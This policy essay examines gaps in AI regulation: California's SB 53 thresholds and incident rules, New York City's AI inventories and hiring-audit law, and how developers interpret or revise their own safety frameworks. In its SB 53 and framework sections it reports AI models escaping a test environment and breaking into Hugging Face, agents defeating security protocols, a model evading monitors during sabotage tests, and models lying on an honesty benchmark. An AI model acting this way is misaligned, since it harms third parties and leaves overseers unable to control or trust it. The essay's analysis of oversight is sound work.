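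Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A level that took 10^26 operations at first would take 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two, and 3.7 × 10^24 after three, which is below even the EU's threshold. A fixed threshold would still catch the largest new models, but it would miss more and more models as capable as those it once covered.

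The same trend is a problem for proposals to control AI internationally by monitoring large computing centres. The post by backslashN gives the example of Plan A, under which developers could publish their algorithmic advances safely because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a dangerous model needs fewer operations, smaller, unmonitored clusters become a risk sooner. backslashN worries that they may soon be a risk or may already be one, but is unsure of having understood the implications correctly.

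California could adopt the EU's threshold of 10^25, which would cover the model in the worked example and any Claude model between the two thresholds. But at the assumed rate of progress, this tenfold cut would offset only about two years of improvement, so the state would have to keep lowering the threshold.

The main objection to a lower threshold is that it would cover start-ups. It would cover some companies that the current one doesn't, but a model with 70 billion active parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would still fall below it, at 6.3 × 10^24 operations. A start-up that modestly changes someone else's very large model would probably be exempt too, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the required amount of computation.

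The law's revenue test also weakens this objection. An early California Assembly analysis describes a revenue threshold of $100 million, which a committee added "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and the final law raised it to $500 million. Companies that cross the compute threshold but fall below the revenue threshold need only publish what a later California Assembly analysis calls a "high-level transparency report", report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The transparency report includes the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and a way to contact the company. The cost of these duties seems small for a company that can afford a training run of 10^25 operations.

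Lawmakers elsewhere have considered thresholds based on spending instead of computation. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, describes some of their bills. A Michigan bill has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. It would probably cover the developer in the worked example if that developer were a large company, because its run would cost about $50 million on chips that sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rent for $2 an hour. But a spending threshold has the same weakness as a compute threshold, because efficiency gains also reduce the money needed to reach a given level of ability.

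The Reason Foundation is more worried about a patchwork of state definitions, which could force developers to follow a dozen different sets of rules. It suggests that states keep to shared national and international standards, with SB 53 as a possible model. A shared definition would make compliance simpler, but every state would have the same gap.

A threshold that attaches duties to the company would close this gap most fully. Once a developer had trained one model above 10^26, its other general-purpose models would need reports too, perhaps with an exception for very weak ones. This would cover the smaller Claude models if Anthropic has trained at least one frontier model, and would exempt most start-ups. It would not cover a capable model from a company that had never crossed the threshold.

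California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature, with the first due by 1 January 2027. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the review must consider whether a definition is simple, whether developers can tell in advance if it applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. These criteria favour definitions based on computation over those based on tests of ability. The department said it would consider public comments only if they arrived before 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic published its figures. It must still assess recent evidence, so it could take the figures into account, but only the legislature can change the law.

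### Models still in development

A frontier model can be large enough for SB 53 to cover and still do harm before the law's main public check, a transparency report due when the developer deploys the model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, and sharing it mainly for development or evaluation does not count. If a company finishes training a model in March, uses it internally to write code and releases it in September, the public report is not due until September.

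The law partly covers the months in between. A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it handles risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. It must also send risk summaries to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. But the law does not require anyone to monitor a model's behaviour during training or testing. It is also unclear when a model in training becomes a frontier model, since the definition refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations.

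In July 2026, two unreleased OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The following month, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier. It now wanted the law to require monitoring of new models throughout development, including training and evaluation, for potentially serious incidents such as breaking into computer systems or obtaining confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements during development.

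Monitoring alone would not have fixed the problem, because the law also defines a reportable incident narrowly. State officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
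- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, a break-in that injures nobody and falls far short of a catastrophe could be a reportable incident only if it counted as deception. Deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it, and someone would have to show that catastrophic risk had increased. A developer could therefore monitor every training run, discover that its model had broken into another company's computers, and have no duty to tell the state. An effective extension would need a wider definition of an incident as well as earlier monitoring. OpenAI's examples suggest that it had such a definition in mind.

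Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames the choice of a narrow law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53, and Wiener told Pho that the veto was a mistake.

OpenAI's proposal might also help OpenAI. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could create a "moat" around established companies, because newer competitors would have to pay for extra staff, monitoring technology and internal reviews. OpenAI said its stronger safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In 2025, while arguing for fewer state requirements, it had warned that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not. Kimura nonetheless thought the new protections might be necessary as models become more advanced.

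How much the extension would protect OpenAI from competition depends mostly on which companies it covers, and that choice matters more than OpenAI's motives. If only large frontier developers had to monitor their models during development, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would have no new costs. But that would leave a gap, since a small company's model can also escape a test environment.

California has since moved towards a broader law. In September, Newsom ordered a review with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which refers to AI agents that had worked, alone and together, to defeat their developers' security protocols. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, released on 18 November. They include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training,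 development and deployment, and wider reporting of incidents. The state would also gain the power to limit the use of AI systems that design their own successors, work that could happen entirely inside a company before any release.

If the legislature adopted all of this, it could close much of the gap in both size and stage. But the objection about start-ups would be stronger than it is against a lower compute threshold, because "all AI companies" includes many that could never afford a frontier model. The legislature could reduce the burden by requiring less of small companies or low-risk systems, but it would then need another rule to decide which ones qualify.

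### Systems missing from the list

Government agencies mostly use AI that someone else built, often in small tools that no compute threshold would cover. Rules for these tools usually begin with an inventory. Once a tool is on the list, someone can assess its risks, publish information about it and deal with complaints. A tool missing from the list may go through none of these steps, even if the agency follows its policy perfectly for every listed tool.

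New York State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli has repeatedly found problems with how public bodies keep track of AI. A 2023 audit examined a sample of New York City agencies, including the police, the education department and the child welfare agency, and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI governance. In 2025, he reported that the state government also lacked an effective AI governance framework for its own agencies.

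A 2026 follow-up found that New York City had only partly carried out the 2023 recommendations, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city had defined AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun to assess risks. But it still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, no consistent citywide standards and no formal process for the public to raise concerns. It relied on agencies to report their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary.

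The city's technology office replied that its annual report in March 2026 had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. The increase could mean that agencies had become better at reporting, that they were using more AI, or both. If the number of tools in use grew faster than the number reported, a record inventory could be less complete than the previous one.

Self-reporting is especially likely to miss chatbots that staff use without permission, because the staff have a reason not to mention them and their managers may not know. Salahuddin and colleagues found that this "shadow AI" was missing from five major governance frameworks. Self-reporting is also likely to miss tools that an agency does not think of as AI. For example, a housing department might buy ordinary software for managing repair requests, and the supplier might later add a feature that ranks the requests by urgency.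 The department has bought nothing new, so nobody fills in a form, but the software now influences whose heating gets fixed first. New York City's hiring-software law raises a similar question, since employers decide for themselves whether it applies to the tools they use.

A city could estimate how many tools its inventory misses by making a second list from other sources, such as purchasing records, network traffic and questions to suppliers. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. Suppose that agencies report 40 tools and a separate search finds 50, including 20 that the agencies reported. The agencies reported 40% of the tools that the search found. If they reported the same share of all their tools, the true total is about 100, and about 30 tools are on neither list.

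This estimate assumes that appearing on one list makes a tool no more likely to appear on the other. In practice, a large and expensive system will probably be on both, and a free chatbot in someone's browser may be on neither. The true total would then be higher than 100. Still, the city would learn more from a rough estimate than from a count of the forms it received.

New York City was due to have an office that could do this work by June 2026. Under laws the City Council passed in 2025, the new Office of Algorithmic Accountability will analyse the tools that city agencies use, evaluate their risks and create a process for complaints. By late summer 2026, City Hall had set aside money for six positions but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

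## Do developers' own safety frameworks bind them?

SB 53 lets developers decide most of what goes into their safety frameworks, so what the law requires of a company depends largely on what the company has promised and how easily the company can reinterpret or withdraw those promises.

### From a test to a pause

In the usual safety framework, as described in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a developer sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause development or release if those safeguards are not in place. Deciding in advance matters because a company with a finished model and impatient customers has strong reasons to find the risk acceptable.

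OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

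The process has five steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. A model that refused them would look less capable than it is.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. It decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff work out how severe harm could happen, choose safeguards against each route, and collect evidence that the safeguards work in a *Safeguards Report*.
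4. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership takes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.
5. If the safeguards fall short, a High model stays unreleased. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what adequate ones would be.

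Test scores alone do not determine these decisions. The committee may weigh all the available evidence when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and "sufficiently minimize" has no numerical definition.

Safety frameworks began as voluntary pledges. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised governments that they would publish them. When Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), twelve companies had published one and six other signatories had not. SB 53 has since given the frameworks legal force in California. In the EU, providers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Whether a company has broken the law can now depend on how it worded its own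 framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation in California remains unclear.

### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the AI safety organisation SaferAI assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving firm promises ("we will") higher scores than loose ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed every score.

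Anthropic's framework came top with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI's with 33%. Cohere's came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best promise that any of the twelve had made on each criterion:

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best promises |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
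| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The overall figure of 54% is three times the median, which suggests that many low scores reflect choice rather than technical difficulty. This is most plausible for governance, where AI companies could appoint risk officers and internal auditors, as banks and nuclear operators have long done. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

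However, the 54% probably overstates what a leading developer could easily promise. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues point out that such companies may face less pressure to keep their promises, which makes ambitious ones easier to make. Taking the highest of twelve partly subjective scores on every criterion also tends to select the generous ones.

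The scores on individual criteria are more informative than the totals. Every framework scored below 25% on specifying how much risk the company would accept, because most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions that anyone could check. A company that decides for itself what risk is acceptable can hardly break a promise to keep risk acceptable. The median score for measures against loss of control over a model was 6%, because the frameworks mostly described research directions instead of safeguards. Nine frameworks scored zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified.

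Other raters might reach different totals. The criteria follow a risk management scheme that SaferAI's researchers helped write, and SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. SaferAI scored Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind, but another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it counted safety research and other documents as well as the frameworks.

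### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

An earlier set of promises can be compared with what companies disclosed about their conduct. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangers and protecting model weights from theft. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looks for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024.

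Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9%, but the company scores they report average 17%.) Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with 92%, partly because those that made no such content passed automatically.

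Many of the commitments were too vague to score reliably. Two researchers answered all 480 questions separately and agreed on 75.6% of them before discussing the rest. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement on questions like these, so their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. For example, one commitment was to "protecting children". Meta earned the point for working with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

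A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, not that the company broke a promise. Apple may have done more than it disclosed, and any company has good reason not to reveal how it protects its model weights. A high score for a framework is also only weak evidence that the framework constrains the company. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promised rather than what they did, and xAI had released Grok 4 without the safety report that its framework promised. They also gave credit for having a threshold without judging whether it was low enough to catch a dangerous model.

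Neither study could show whether the promises changed anything. For example, all 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, but a company selling a model would advertise that anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to publish what they changed as a result.

### OpenAI and the meaning of "in conjunction with"

Specific disputes show more clearly how a framework works under pressure. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes four and sorts them into *evading*, *ignoring* and *changing* the rules. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' safety promises and wants stricter rules. The group selected these cases as failures, so they are weak evidence of how often companies keep their promises.

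The first case, which Gallagher classes as evasion, concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards", although it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

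For a model with High cybersecurity capability, the Preparedness Framework lists safeguards against *misalignment* to have in place before "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research. If it is also good at hacking, it might disable the company's controls.

OpenAI did monitor the model's use inside the company, but only after the fact. OpenAI's full report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, concedes that such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use. OpenAI explained that it did not need one. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

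The phrase appears in the framework's column describing the risk, but the column listing the required safeguards has no such condition. A separate table also lists a misalignment report as the response when a model combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any category. If OpenAI's reading were right, the extra line for cybersecurity would add very little. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary from April 2025, had already identified cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. The text therefore supports OpenAI's critics, though the mention of autonomy in the risk column gives OpenAI a reasonable argument.

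Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this. The evidence in its own report was mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. But OpenAI thought the model's results on simulated networks suggested better "long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre saw it make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. When OpenAI was unsure whether the model was High in cybersecurity, it assumed that it was, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy despite being unsure about that too.

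The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. OpenAI based its judgement about autonomy on indirect tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release.

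The dispute returned in July, after two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards for internal use. The break-in does not settle the argument about the wording, because it began in a test environment and involved different models. OpenAI later said the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in, which suggests the company had effective protection but did not apply it to the models that needed it.

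OpenAI's practice has since moved towards its critics' position. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, presents alignment tests and close monitoring as part of internal deployment.

### Google and xAI

Google's case, which Gallagher also calls evasion, depends on whether an update produced a new model. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, while the standard Gemini 3 Pro model had scored 31.1%. Google's framework, as Gallagher quotes it, requires an evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

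The Midas Project asked whether Google had published a new evaluation. A spokesperson replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google's "additional safety evaluations" had confirmed that the update was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

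That inference is plausible but unproven, since a model can also score higher when it has more time to reason. Whichever model it was, Google may have kept its promise, because the quoted passage requires an evaluation and Google said it had done one. But outsiders could not check this, or learn what the evaluation found, until after people had started using the system.

xAI had the most precise rule of the four companies. Its framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI's reply was that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher counts this as ignoring the rules and argues that honesty matters more in a coding model, because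 it can take actions on a user's behalf.

If Gallagher's account of the rule is complete, this is the clearest breach of the four. But it is more like the OpenAI case than the labels suggest, since both companies claimed an exception that did not appear beside the requirement. xAI's case differs mainly because its limit was a number, so readers can see that 71.9 exceeds 50 without having to interpret the word "severe".

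A developer can meet a precise limit without making its model trustworthy. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking model scored 49%. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but the model would be within the limit only if 49% were the rate of lying.) A model that lies in 49% of test cases is hardly more trustworthy than one that lies in 51%, yet xAI could release the first and not the second. The score might have been an accident or the result of training aimed at the benchmark, and it is impossible to tell which from the number alone. Goodhart's law predicts this problem for any published limit.

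### Anthropic's two documents

In the episode that Gallagher considers most important, Anthropic changed a promise rather than breaking it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, has defended the change. According to Gallagher, he said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a commercially disastrous slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Kaplan explained the change more simply, telling TIME magazine that Anthropic could not make commitments alone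 while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky's argument is worth taking seriously, even for people who wanted Anthropic to keep the pause. The same company runs the test, interprets the result and faces the consequence, so a harsher consequence gives it a stronger reason to interpret the result favourably. A milder one might produce more honest testing. But the same reasoning also supports keeping the pause and having someone outside the company judge the tests. Kaplan's argument would still apply, because a pause by one company does little if its competitors carry on.

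The old commitment was also weaker than some descriptions suggest. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause from version 2.2, published in May 2025, under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. The highest score they gave, 34%, was for that earlier version and does not apply to version 3.0. They credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done when they weakened their own commitments.

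A second, less noticed change came in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, when Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. Stelling and colleagues also judged the older policy more comprehensive and scored it instead of the new framework. In Gallagher's view, the law now bound Anthropic only to vague promises, while its detailed ones were voluntary.

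OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement. On 28 May, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework that covers legal requirements in California and the EU. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, only the legal framework depends on compute thresholds. The voluntary Preparedness Framework can therefore cover a capable model that is too small for SB 53.

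Companies can have innocent reasons for keeping two documents, since a legal filing has to follow the statute's terms and a working policy may need more frequent revision. But a law that punishes broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less wherever the law applies. If a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex happened now, OpenAI might argue that its legal duty lay in the newer document, not the one its critics quoted. That argument might not succeed, partly because SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

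Changing a rule fits neither kind of decoupling. A company that drops its promise to pause and then does not pause is following its policy, but the policy fails because it no longer requires a pause. SB 53 does little to prevent such changes. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described the law to Nolan as requiring companies to adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed".

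### Do self-written rules drift towards the weakest?

Gallagher concludes from these cases that self-written rules "will converge on the weakest rules". He also describes a similar prediction from July 2024, in which Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that the investors and computing suppliers who fund training runs costing billions of dollars would not tolerate safety promises that reduced their returns. They thought even a company that started out committed to safety would have to behave like its competitors to keep these backers.

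Some frameworks have become weaker. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions from the two companies that revised theirs during the study. In early 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outsiders fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a dangerous acceleration of AI research. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates" and replaces three named safety councils with an "appropriate governance function".

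Several frameworks could also spread such changes from company to company, because they measure risk against what competitors have already released. Each weak release then makes the next one look less harmful. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much a model would add to the risk from competitors' models. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

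Suppose three developers' safeguards score 9, 8 and 4. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the first two could drop to 5 if they met the other conditions. The clause lets standards fall towards the weakest developer's, but not below that level unless that developer weakens its own. Without such a clause, a careful company might lose customers to a careless one while making the public no safer, which is why the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, warns against fixed thresholds.

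The evidence for drift is much stronger than the evidence for convergence on the weakest rules. Scores in Stelling and colleagues' study still ranged from 8% to 34%, though a single round of scoring cannot show whether the gap is closing. Revisions also go in different directions. OpenAI's 2025 version dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks, but according to the April 2025 commentary, it handled misalignment during internal use much better than the previous version. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can weaken its wording while its practice stays the same or improves.

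OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 is also evidence that developers' own rules can bind them. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model in development, might be Critical in cybersecurity, and it then began monitoring every use of the model with software tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had also paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. The monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered. OpenAI also said that its framework had led it to strengthen safeguards in June 2025, when its models approached the High threshold for biology.

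The framework's threshold probably caused some of these costly steps. The extra monitoring of Astra followed directly from the finding of 7 August. The two-week pause is harder to attribute to the framework because it came after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's models had just attacked another business, and the company might well have paused to improve its security without any framework. Reuters reported that in September OpenAI also shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

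OpenAI nonetheless kept control of every decision. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, announced both that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Because OpenAI announced both findings together, it is debatable whether that requirement ever took effect. Before this announcement, OpenAI had continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls, and it had restarted the large training run on 28 August. OpenAI had also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but on 18 August it was still describing the update as future work.

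OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model respected safety restrictions better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but was harder to monitor. When testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. Monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on, so a different judge might have wanted more evidence before release. OpenAI may have been right to release the model, but its framework did not require anyone outside the company to agree.

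Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, sees an advantage in leaving such decisions to developers. In Gallagher's summary, he argues that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. The Astra case gives this some support. OpenAI's monitoring included detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each word or word fragment. A legislature listing required safeguards in early 2025 might well have left these out, and amending the list could have taken years.

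But flexibility about methods does not require companies to have the final say on whether they have done enough. Gallagher accepts that policymakers should not write technical standards and points to financial accounting, where a specialist nonprofit writes the rules for US companies under the supervision of a federal regulator. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar division for AI, in which government would set the outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

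The four disputes would have needed different remedies. An independent body empowered to interpret frameworks could have decided, before release, what OpenAI's wording meant and whether xAI's limit covered coding models. An auditor with access to Google's evaluations could have checked whether they covered the updated Deep Think. Neither would have stopped Anthropic from removing its pause commitment, because an auditor can only check a company against the promises it still makes. Preventing the removal would have required a minimum standard that Anthropic could not rewrite. Kaplan's objection would remain unless that standard also applied to Anthropic's competitors.

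## What happened when New York City required bias audits of hiring software?

Since July 2023, a New York City law has required employers to have certain hiring software independently audited for bias every year. It was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial AI systems. But the city set no minimum standard for the software to meet, and it left employers to decide whether the law applied to them.

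### What the law requires

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer that uses such a tool in the city has three main duties:

1. An independent auditor must have carried out a bias audit of the tool within the past year.
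2. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website, with the date it began using the tool.
3. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

A first violation costs up to $500 and each later one between $500 and $1,500. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The city can also ask a court to order an employer to comply.

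The law requires employers to publish audit results, but it doesn't require any particular result. If an audit finds that a tool selects men twice as often as women, the employer can publish that finding and keep using the tool. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but a different city agency enforces the city's anti-discrimination law.

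Candidates themselves have little protection. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, if one is available, but the employer does not have to offer one. Someone who objects to the software may have to apply elsewhere.

The law was supposed to work through publicity. As *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) explains the reasoning, job seekers would learn which employers used biased tools, employers would worry about their reputations, and vendors would compete to sell fairer software. For this to happen, employers have to publish the audits, job seekers have to find them, and the numbers have to measure how the employer's tool treats people.

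### The impact ratio

An auditor first calculates each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The *impact ratio* compares that rate with the highest one:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. The auditor calculates these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, such as Asian women. The required audit does not cover age or disability.

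Under the *four-fifths rule*, US federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.80 as a rough indication that a selection method may be discriminatory. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 does not adopt it. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes a sample audit of a tool for scoring "culture fit" in which Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, and an employer with those results would satisfy the law by publishing them.

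The ratio is also unstable for small groups. That sample includes only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median. If three more of them had, their ratio would have doubled to 0.67.

For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the *scoring rate*, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. Employers rarely have room to interview half of their applicants, so this measure can miss bias among the top scorers, who are the ones interviewed. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 from each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, which means the groups have equal scoring rates. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them come from the first group, the ratio of the two groups' interview rates is 0.11.

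### How pooled data can hide bias

Several employers often rent the same tool, and an auditor may combine their data. This can produce a ratio that describes none of them. In this hypothetical example, two employers use one tool:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 0.63 for group B |
| Employer 2 | 10 of 100 (10%) | 54 of 160 (34%) | 0.30 for group A |
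| Both combined | 90 of 200 (45%) | 74 of 200 (37%) | 0.82 for group B |

Each employer's figure is well below 0.80, but the combined figure is above it because the two disparities run in opposite directions and partly cancel out. The combined figure is also misleading about which group is worse off at Employer 2, where group A's chance of selection is less than a third of group B's.

The city's rule would allow both employers to publish the 0.82. An employer may rely on pooled data if it has given the auditor its own data, or if it has never used the tool before. It may do so even when it has enough data for a separate audit, so in one of the rule's examples, an employer with three years of statistically significant data can choose between an audit of its own data and a pooled one. The employers in the pool do not have to be hiring for the same kind of job, so a bank's trainee analysts and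 a retailer's warehouse staff can go into the same calculation.

Pooling data across employers gives small employers a steadier estimate of how a tool behaves in general. If the tool selects three of five applicants from each group, rejecting one more person changes the ratio from 1.00 to 0.67. Large employers don't need to pool for this reason. The city could have let small employers pool their data and required everyone else to publish their own ratios beside the pooled ones.

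Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), found that different employers had published audits with many identical results. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all covering tools from the vendor HireVue, appeared to draw on the same analyses. The researchers could not establish why, though pooling data across employers would be a lawful explanation. Readers of a pooled audit often could not tell how much of its data came from the employer that posted it.

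### Why a missing audit proves little

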